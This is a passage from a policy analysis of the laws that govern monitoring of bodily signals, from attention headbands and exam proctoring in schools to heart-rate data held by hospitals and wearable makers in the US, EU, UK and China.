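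The FTC proposed writing schools' power to consent on parents' behalf into the COPPA rule, but left it out of the final version. That power still rests on the agency's guidance, which is easier to change than a rule and leaves more room for dispute over what counts as an educational purpose.

In 2023 the agency accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and leaving schools to handle parental consent. As in the Kurbo case, the settlement required the company to delete models built with data it had collected without proper consent.

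### State laws and the right to refuse

State student-privacy laws add limits on vendors. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, a model for many other states, bars companies that run school services from selling pupils' information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles for purposes unrelated to school. It covers biometric and health information. These limits protect pupils even if their parents never read a consent form, but they don't let parents refuse a monitoring device such as a headband. The law allows companies to use de-identified data to improve their products.

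Biometric laws are stricter but often don't cover physiological signals. Florida forbids schools to collect students' biometric information, but defines this mainly as characteristics used to identify people, so the ban probably doesn't cover attention headbands. New York banned facial recognition in schools in 2023 and left decisions on other biometric tools to local schools. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a written release and lets people sue, but it covers only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. It might cover a gaze tracker that maps the face, but it would not cover an EEG headband. Newer laws on neural data mostly apply to consumer companies and do little to restrict public schools.

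| Law | What it covers | Who can consent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Stored recordings at federally funded schools | Parent; student from 18 or on entering higher education | Vendors can receive data as "school officials" |
| PPRA | Evaluations that reveal mental problems and seven other matters | Parent; adult or emancipated student | Attention scores, and doubt about passive sensing |
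| COPPA | Commercial online services collecting data from under-13s | Parent, or the school for educational purposes | Ends at 13 |
| California student-privacy law | Vendors' sale and use of pupils' data | Limits do not depend on consent | No right to refuse monitoring |
| Illinois BIPA | Listed biometric identifiers held by private bodies | The person, or a legal representative | EEG and pulse are not listed |

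A parent who does not want a child's attention scored has no general federal right to refuse. COPPA comes closest, but the school can consent in the parent's place, and the protection ends when the child turns 13. None of the three federal laws gives pupils a formal say until they become adults, enter higher education or, under the PPRA, become legally independent. This excludes even teenagers old enough to understand the monitoring.

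University students decide for themselves whether to consent to monitoring, but COPPA doesn't protect them and the PPRA was written mainly for elementary and secondary schools. FERPA still lets a university share their recordings without that consent if the vendor receiving them qualifies as a school official.

### Remote exam proctoring

Exam proctoring is the form of monitoring students are most likely to have experienced. The software typically records the webcam, microphone and screen during a test taken at home. Some products also estimate where the student is looking and flag repeated glances away from the screen for a person to review. A student who looks away may be reading hidden notes, but may also be thinking or have a tic.

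The best-known American ruling concerns a webcam scan of a student's bedroom. In 2021 Aaron Ogletree, a student at Ohio's public Cleveland State University, had health problems that prevented him from taking a chemistry test on campus. About two hours before the test, the university told him he would have to show his bedroom to the webcam. He objected that confidential papers were lying out and he had no time to put them away, but he complied, and the scan took less than a minute.

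In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal district court held that a webcam scan of a student's room before an online exam was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The court found that people reasonably expect privacy in their homes, even though webcams are common and the scan was brief. It then weighed that privacy interest against the university's legitimate interest in preventing cheating. It doubted that scans were necessary, since the university used them inconsistently and had other ways to prevent cheating, such as assigning a final paper instead of an exam. The court therefore ruled that the scan was unreasonable.

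The ruling does not settle whether tracking a student's eyes is a search, because Ogletree did not challenge the webcam recording during the test. One district court's decision does not bind other courts, and the Fourth Amendment does not apply to private universities. But the same reasoning could help a student at a public university who had to wear a sensor at home, because a judge would again ask what the university gained and whether it had a less intrusive alternative.

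Students at private universities have sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), with mixed results. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim against DePaul University over face recognition in exam software. BIPA exempts financial institutions covered by a federal financial privacy law, and DePaul qualified because it is involved in student lending. Vendors can't rely on that exemption as easily, and another judge let claims against the proctoring company Respondus go ahead. These cases concerned face scans, and a company that recorded only where students looked would have a better defence, even though eye movements can also identify people.

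A 2022 California law allows proctoring companies to collect, keep, use and disclose only the personal information they need to provide the proctoring. A company could probably justify checking a student's gaze during an exam, but it would struggle to justify keeping the eye-movement record for years or using it to train a model of dyslexia.

Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in 2021 over its use of Respondus. The authority found that the university had no valid legal basis for processing students' biometric data, and rejected consent as a basis because of the power imbalance between students and the university. So although the AI Act permits gaze tracking in exams, a university that uses it still has to satisfy the GDPR.

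The European Commission's draft guidelines may also create a loophole. In one example, a human proctor notices a student looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm the suspicion. The Commission would exempt this system from the high-risk rules, reasoning that it only improves a completed human task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and analysing a student's typing and mouse movements for signs of cheating looks very much like profiling. The proctor's suspicion is also hardly a completed task, since the AI report may determine whether there is an investigation. If the example stays in the final guidelines, a vendor could avoid the safeguards by having a person click on each student first.

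### China's general privacy law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to schools as well as companies. It classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. For older pupils, biometric and health information is still sensitive. A school must have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity to process any sensitive information.

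On paper, this law covers a 12-year-old's attention score more clearly than any of the American laws does, because it applies regardless of which sensor produced the score or what the score reveals. But it does not prohibit classroom monitoring as such. The school in Jinhua already claimed to have parental consent for its EEG headbands, so much depends on how strictly officials interpret the necessity requirement.

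### Whether schools should be banned from inferring emotions

The main advantage of a ban is that it applies before a school buys anything. American parents have to find out about the headband, work out which law applies and persuade an agency to act. By then, the vendor may have a year of recordings. A ban also spares head teachers from judging a vendor's accuracy claims, which few are equipped to do.

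The case for the ban is stronger if it rests mainly on the school's power over its pupils rather than on the unreliability of current models. Critics can object that models may learn to detect distress reliably, in which case a permanent ban could keep a useful tool from pupils who need it. Greater accuracy would not remove the concern about power, because a teacher who always knew when a pupil was bored or frightened would have more power over that pupil than one who relied on a faulty headband.

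Another objection is that the ban restricts the wrong things. It stops a school from measuring boredom with a wristband but lets it track a student's eyes during an exam that decides whether they graduate. A false accusation of cheating can do far more damage than a false boredom score. This is a good reason to bring the high-risk duties for exam software into force sooner, but not to allow the wristband, which would add a second source of error to a student's record.

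The cost to pupils with disabilities is the most serious objection, though it is smaller than it first appears. An eye tracker that lets a paralysed pupil choose letters on a screen infers no emotion, so the ban does not touch it. Neither does a seizure alarm. The European Commission also accepts emotion recognition that assists students with autism or improves access for blind or deaf people, for example by helping them understand what others are feeling. (Such a tool analyses classmates, who may not have agreed to it.)

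Aids that monitor a disabled pupil's own state are difficult cases. A child who can't speak might benefit from a wristband that warns a carer of rising distress before the child is overwhelmed. A teenager with ADHD might want a private signal when her concentration drifts. If the device has a CE mark as a medical product and the pupil has a specific need for it, the school may be able to use the exception. A small company making a simple aid may not be able to afford medical certification. Its product would then probably be illegal in school, though the family could use it at home.

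The Commission could allow some uncertified aids without reopening classrooms to general monitoring. It already suggests a written expert opinion as a safeguard for medical and safety uses. It could accept such an opinion for an uncertified aid if the pupil wants the aid and the readings go only to the pupil, or to a named carer when the pupil can't act on them alone. The school would still have to show that the aid works for that child, and it could not use the readings in grades or discipline. Since the Commission can't rewrite the ban through guidelines, legislators might have to add this exception to the Act.

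## Rules for monitoring in hospitals, clinics and at home

Hospitals and clinics have far more freedom than schools to record and analyse bodily signals, because much of their work depends on it. In the United States, the EU and the UK, a hospital can generally use a patient's heart-rate recording for care without asking for consent to that use. US protection depends mostly on who holds the recording, so the same data may be well protected on a hospital's computer and much less protected on a watch company's. The EU protects the data in both places, but from 2029 it will let researchers and companies apply to use the data unless the person opts out.

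### One heart rate in four settings

Suppose a woman has a heart operation. A bedside monitor records her heart rate in hospital, and her clinic sends her home with a chest patch. Months later she buys a watch, and eventually she sends its readings to her cardiologist.

| Source of the heart rate | Who holds it | Main US rules | Usual ground in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor | The hospital and its suppliers | HIPAA | Medical care |
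| Patch from the clinic | The clinic and the company it hired | HIPAA, for both | Medical care |
| Watch she bought | The watch company | FTC rules and state law | Her explicit consent |
| Watch readings sent to the doctor | Both, in separate copies | HIPAA for the doctor's copy only | Medical care for the doctor, consent for the company |

HIPAA binds health plans, most health care providers and their "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable health information on their behalf. *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies this definition to six situations. A developer is a business associate if a clinic hires it to monitor patients, but not if a doctor only recommends its app and the patient uses it to send the doctor a report. Linking the app to the hospital's records at the patient's request doesn't make the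 developer a business associate.

The patient can hardly be expected to notice the difference, because in both cases her doctor names a product, she installs it and the doctor receives her readings. One company can sell both versions, and if it keeps their data separate, it has to follow HIPAA only for the version it provides to the clinic.

If a patient asks a hospital to send her records to an app she has chosen, HIPAA doesn't restrict what the app does with them. The hospital can't refuse just because it distrusts the app, according to JD Supra's *New HIPAA Guidance for Medical App*.

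Such transfers are about to become easier. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a revision published in November gives hospitals 15 days to answer a patient's request for records and makes transfers to personal health apps free. The old limit was 30 days, and hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. Patients need this right, as a 2025 case shows. Concentra, a Texas health provider, paid $112,500 to settle allegations that it failed to give a man his records on time, despite six requests (Barnes & Thornburg, *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*). But as records move into apps more quickly, more of them will end up outside HIPAA.

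### What a US hospital can do without asking

HIPAA lets a hospital use and share identifiable records without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Treatment includes showing a patient's heart-rate recording to a nurse in a remote monitoring room, and payment includes sending an insurer the details it needs to pay for the monitoring. Operations include checking whether the monitor's alerts work, training staff and planning the hospital's business.

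HHS says hospitals may ask for consent to these uses but don't have to. A patient can ask the hospital to restrict these uses, but the hospital can usually refuse. The hospital must limit what it discloses for payment and operations to the minimum necessary, but this limit doesn't apply when it sends records to another provider for treatment. So HIPAA alone would not have required the Mayo Clinic to ask patients before using its room sensors for their care.

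For other purposes the hospital generally needs a signed authorisation, unless another exception applies, such as one for public health or some research. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) specifically requires one for most marketing and for selling identifiable records. The form must describe the information, the recipients, each purpose and when the permission ends. It must also warn that the recipient may pass the data on and that HIPAA may then no longer protect it. The patient can revoke the authorisation in writing, but this doesn't undo what the hospital has already done. The hospital can't make treatment depend on a signature, with a few exceptions such as treatment within a research study.

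This is a much better form of consent than a general admission form, but hospitals can often avoid it. HIPAA counts "creating de-identified health information" as a health care operation, so a hospital can remove the listed identifiers without asking patients and then sell the recordings. The rule against selling patients' data therefore does little to protect a heart trace.

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes about a session and keeps apart from the main record. It doesn't extend this protection to a depression score that a model calculates from wristband data, although the score might reveal as much. A hospital can also run a new model on an old recording without asking the patient, if the purpose is treatment or improving its own services.

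### Where consumer law takes over

The FTC points out that HIPAA does not cover many makers of fitness trackers and connected blood pressure cuffs, but they must still obey consumer protection law, which bans deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. A company that promises to keep heart rates private can therefore break the law by sharing them. The ban on deception restricts companies less when they make few promises about privacy.

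The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* covers companies that keep electronic health records for individuals, if the product can draw information from more than one source. An app that combines a watch's readings with what the wearer types in would normally qualify. The company must notify customers within 60 days of discovering a breach, and must also tell the FTC and, in larger cases, the media. The rule counts sharing data without the customer's authorisation as a breach, even if no hacker is involved.

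The FTC gained the power to enforce the rule in 2010 but brought its first case in 2023. It accused GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, of giving Facebook and Google details of its users' medicines and illnesses, and the company paid $1.5 million. The maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000 over similar sharing. GoodRx's penalty was about 0.2% of its 2022 revenue, so the order to change its practices probably mattered more.

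In September 2026 the FTC withdrew its 2021 statement applying its breach notification rule to health apps. Apps must still report breaches, because the FTC wrote the same position into the rule itself in 2024, as its *Rescission of Policy Statement* explains. The title of Johnson (2026), *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, could suggest otherwise. Uneven enforcement is a more serious problem than the withdrawal, and *Ring the Alarm* (Tatum, 2026) criticises the FTC for it.

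The FTC still brings health privacy cases. In July 2026, it and authorities in California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that the company shared patients' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims* noted in September that the authorities had not yet proved them in court.

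Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers vital signs and bodily measurements, as well as health information that a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide what the customer asked for, and separate consent to share it. It needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year, to sell the data. Customers can have their data deleted and can sue over violations. A watch company in Washington would therefore need a customer's consent to infer depression from their heart rate for its own purposes. The act exempts properly de-identified data and records that HIPAA covers.

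Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue. States can also use general privacy laws. California's attorney general alleged, among other things, that the health website Healthline shared with advertisers article titles suggesting that readers had a particular diagnosis. Healthline agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.55 million to settle the case. The same reasoning could apply to a company that shared a diagnosis it had inferred from someone's pulse.

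Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in November 2025, would narrow the gap between states by having HHS write rules similar to HIPAA's for health data held by apps and makers of wearables. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### When monitoring software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A program intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a device, but the law excludes software intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle from the definition. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes this software from physical wellness products, some of which are devices that the FDA chooses not to regulate.

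The FDA revised its policy on wellness products in January 2026 (*General Wellness*, 2026). Wearables can now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen and similar measures without FDA review if they don't pierce the skin and the maker sells them only for wellness. If the values resemble those doctors use, the maker must have validated them. The table applies the policy to several kinds of monitoring.

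| Product | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Watch showing sleep, pulse and validated blood pressure for fitness | Wellness product |
| Headband that records EEG and claims to improve concentration | Wellness product |
| App that tracks sleep and work to help people live well with anxiety | Wellness product |
| Watch that screens for high blood pressure | Medical device |
| Patch that alerts nurses when a patient is getting worse | Medical device |
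| Sensor that estimates blood glucose through tiny needles | Outside the policy, because it pierces the skin |

The first and fourth rows could describe the same hardware. Whoop, which makes a fitness band, received an FDA warning letter in 2025 over a blood pressure feature. The agency withdrew the letter in June 2026 after the company changed the feature (Reuter, 2026, *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*). A company can therefore collect much the same signal with or without FDA review, depending on how it presents the result.

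The FDA judges whether a wellness product is low-risk by asking whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people unless specific controls are applied. None of these questions concerns what happens to the data, so a band that sent its wearer's stress levels to advertisers could still qualify as low-risk. The FDA also warns that a product can fit its wellness policy without being shown to work.

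Full device review is stricter but has a similar focus. Makers of monitoring devices usually have to show that their product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA also reviews the cybersecurity of connected devices, which helps keep hackers out but doesn't limit what the manufacturer does with the recordings. Faegre Drinker (2026) therefore advises companies to treat HIPAA separately from the FDA's concern with clinical validity.

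This division is defensible, since engineers and doctors who can test a heart monitor may know little about data sales. But FDA clearance is not evidence that a product protects privacy, so a hospital has to ask separately what data the company keeps and whether it uses that data to train models.

### Medical care and consent in Europe

Under the GDPR, a hospital that uses health data needs a general legal basis and must also meet the exception for medical care, which covers staff who have a duty of confidentiality. A public hospital's general basis is usually its public task. UK law follows the same pattern.

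Consent would often be a poor basis for keeping hospital records. A patient who needs monitoring after surgery is not really free to refuse the record-keeping that goes with it, and an unconscious patient can't agree at all. If a patient withdrew consent, the hospital might have to erase readings that doctors still needed. Patients still have the right to refuse the monitoring itself, and the failures over Oxevision mostly concerned that right.

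The exception for medical care doesn't cover every use of records that a hospital might consider care. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, a Google company, records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that would warn staff of acute kidney injury. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected their records to be used this way. Most of the patients had no kidney injury, and testing software on their records did nothing for their treatment. The trust had to change its practices but was not fined.

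A hospital must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of health data normally meets that test. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, show that it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to patients and explain how the hospital will reduce them. For a chest patch, the hospital should be able to explain why it needs a reading every few seconds, why the manufacturer has to receive the readings and what else someone could infer from them. If the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards, the hospital must consult the regulator before monitoring starts.

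This assessment is more demanding than anything HIPAA requires before a hospital starts using data for operations. But the hospital assesses its own project and generally doesn't have to publish the result, so patients can't easily find out whether it considered a manufacturer's plans to reuse their data.

### Device law and the AI Act

EU device law puts most software that monitors vital signs in a class that needs approval from an independent testing organisation. It puts the software in a higher class if a change in the signal could mean immediate danger. AI that needs this approval is also high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker will have the same duties as the maker of high-risk school software, but they will apply from August 2028, eight months after the duties for school software.

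However, patients will get fewer rights from the Act than students. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including education, for which people must be told that a system helps make decisions about them. The right to an explanation and the requirement that public bodies assess the effect on fundamental rights apply to the same list. AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on it. The Act therefore entitles students to be told when software helps grade them, but patients whom software marks as likely to deteriorate have to rely on the GDPR and medical law.

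The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, so it doesn't protect patients. A psychiatric clinic may use a wristband to infer a patient's mood if it follows the Act's rules for high-risk systems and other applicable law. This use is defensible if the result helps treat the patient, but a patient detained in hospital depends on staff at least as much as a pupil depends on a teacher.

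Great Britain has its own device rules and no equivalent of the AI Act, so its hospitals rely more on data protection law, NHS guidance and their contracts.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give people better electronic access to their records for their own care. It also creates a common system for "secondary use", meaning uses beyond the patient's care, such as research, policy and statistics. Secondary use starts on 26 March 2029 for most data, including hospital records, readings from medical devices and data from wellness apps. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in March 2031.

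A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Permitted purposes include health research and training or testing algorithms for medical devices and other health products. Nobody may use the data for advertising, to set someone's insurance premium or to make other decisions that harm the person. Users will work in a secure computer system, normally with anonymised data. Those who show that they need individual records that remain linkable may receive pseudonymised ones, but they may not try to identify anyone.

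The woman's heart rate could enter this system from the hospital, the patch and the watch company, since makers of wellness apps also have to supply data unless they are very small businesses. Her consent won't be required, but she can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change her mind later. Opting out won't affect permits that an access body has already granted. Countries may also let public bodies override an opt-out for certain important public purposes.

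For a company training a foundation model, this should be a better route than buying recordings from a data broker, because an authority checks the purpose first and the law forbids the most damaging uses. The opt-out also avoids much of the bias that can arise when a dataset includes only people who signed a form. But an opt-out protects only people who know about it, and few people who buy a watch will think to look for one at a national health authority.

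Users may take only non-personal results out of the secure system, but a trained model might reveal whose data it was trained on. Access bodies will have to decide whether to release such models, and they should require the membership inference tests that developers rarely run now.

### Research and quality improvement

US rules on human research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An ethics board has to approve it unless an exemption applies, and participants normally have to consent. The board can waive consent only if the study is low-risk and would be impracticable with consent, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. To use identifiable records under a waiver, researchers must also show that they can't practicably do the study without the identifiers. HIPAA sets similar conditions for waiving authorisation,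 including a plan to protect identifiers and destroy them as soon as possible.

If a hospital does ask for authorisation, the permission may cover the creation of a research database and may never expire.

The definition in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* counts improving a hospital's own services as health care operations, not research, provided that producing general knowledge is not the main purpose. For example, a hospital can use last year's heart-rate recordings to adjust its alert thresholds and reduce false alarms for nurses without consent or ethics board approval. If it runs the same analysis mainly to learn which thresholds work best in hospitals generally, it is doing research.

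The difference between research and quality improvement is hard to apply because it depends on the project's purpose, and a hospital can have both purposes at once. Publishing the results doesn't settle which one a project is. The trial by Khanna and colleagues was clearly research because it switched monitoring on and off to compare the results, whereas Houston Methodist used patches on its wards as part of care and then published what happened. A hospital that wants to avoid review has an incentive to call a project quality improvement. The risk to the patient may be the same either way, so a sensible hospital would send any project that shares identifiable recordings with a company to an independent reviewer.

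De-identified recordings usually fall outside both sets of US rules. The research rules apply mainly to federally funded studies and to institutions that accept them voluntarily. A watch company can therefore often train a model on its customers' heart rates without ethics review. In Europe, it would have to comply with the GDPR. European researchers often rely on the public interest in research as their legal basis for using data, but ethics committees may still require consent to take part.

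### Bought devices and hired companies

The legal gap for devices people buy themselves exists largely in the United States. It makes little sense for the protection of heart-rate data to depend on whether a clinic signed a contract with the company that recorded it. Washington State's approach is better because it bases protection on the type of data, and the federal bill would do something similar nationwide. Extending HIPAA to watch companies would be a mistake, since its broad permission for operations was written for organisations that provide or pay for care. A watch company could rely on that permission to use customers' data internally, without asking them, for purposes unrelated to their health.

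Pergolizzi and colleagues report that wearable makers generally use their terms to claim ownership of the data and broad discretion over its use. They think clinicians should explain the risks to patients. Few doctors will have read the terms, but one who recommends a watch could at least tell the patient that the company's copy of the data won't have the protection of a medical record.

Companies that work for hospitals may use identifiable data only as their contract with the hospital allows, and patients never see that contract. The companies need the hospital's permission even to de-identify the data for their own purposes. Hospitals should refuse that permission by default and, if they grant it, name the company and the purpose in their privacy notice.

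Enforcement against these companies can take years. In December 2020, an intruder entered the systems of MMG Fusion, a Maryland software company, and disclosed patients' information. The company failed to report it, and HHS announced a settlement in March 2026, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. MMG admitted no wrongdoing. Other recent HIPAA cases have also concentrated on security. In April 2026, HHS (2026) announced four settlements over ransomware attacks that affected more than 427,000 people. Such cases protect patients from criminals but do not prevent companies from reusing patient data in ways the contract permits.

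The UK regulator can fine a supplier directly. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, a software company serving the NHS, £3.07 million over a 2022 ransomware attack that exposed the data of 79,404 people. The stolen data included instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who were receiving care there.

Patients in the United States can't sue under HIPAA, and their other claims often fail. A former patient of the University of Chicago's hospital sued after it shared records with Google for research on predictive models. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because he had not shown that the sharing harmed him. A patient whose heart trace was used to train a product would have the same difficulty showing harm.

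### Findings nobody asked for

Models trained on electrocardiograms can use a few heartbeats to estimate a person's age and sex and detect signs of a weak heart. Chamsi-Pasha and Chamsi-Pasha describe how they can also detect past episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, from a recording made while the heart is beating normally. Monitoring a patient after knee surgery could therefore reveal heart disease that nobody was looking for.

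No general US statute specifies when a clinician must disclose or act on an inference drawn from monitoring data. Ordinary negligence law probably requires a reasonable response once a clinician has seen a credible warning of a serious, treatable condition. It is much less clear whether anyone has to look for warnings in months of watch data that a patient sends in. Clinics can reduce the risk by telling patients plainly who will read the data and how often, and that nobody monitors it at night.

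Chamsi-Pasha and Chamsi-Pasha write that it is unresolved whether the developer, the clinician or the hospital is responsible when an AI system is wrong. They cite an American Heart Association statement suggesting that a doctor's liability should be limited to using an approved algorithm as its label directs. That would reassure doctors, but it gives little guidance on inferences the label doesn't cover.

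Telling patients about every finding can harm them, because many findings are false or hard to interpret. In the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, watches warned 2,161 of about 419,000 people of a possible irregular pulse. Of the 450 who later returned a heart monitor patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The others still faced worry and further tests, though some may have had atrial fibrillation at another time, since it can come and go.

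Under the FDA's 2026 policy, a watch sold as a wellness device may suggest seeing a health professional but may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This discourages untested diagnoses, but the wearer arrives at the clinic with a warning that neither she nor the doctor can interpret.

A patient's right to see an inference also depends on how the hospital uses it. HIPAA gives patients access to records the hospital uses to make decisions about them. That should include a risk score that changed a patient's treatment, but might not include one calculated only to test a model. Under the European Health Data Space's rules for secondary use, researchers who find something significant about a person's health must tell the access body, which informs the organisation that supplied the data. That organisation informs the patient or their doctor, as national law provides, unless the patient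 has asked not to be told.

Geneticists have faced a similar problem for longer, because sequencing a genome for one disease can reveal the risk of another. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends that laboratories look for changes in a list of genes where doctors can do something useful about the risk, and since 2014 it has accepted that patients may decline. Hospitals could adopt the same approach for continuous monitoring. Before switching on a model, they would list the inferences it may make, include only those accurate enough to act on, and assign someone to respond to each.

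An untreated dangerous heart rhythm would belong on that list. A dementia risk calculated from a night of sleep data generally would not, unless the patient had asked for it, because it may not lead to useful treatment and could hurt her chances if she applies for long-term care insurance. Recording the score in her file without telling her would be worse than telling her or never calculating it, since staff and perhaps an insurer could learn it before she did.
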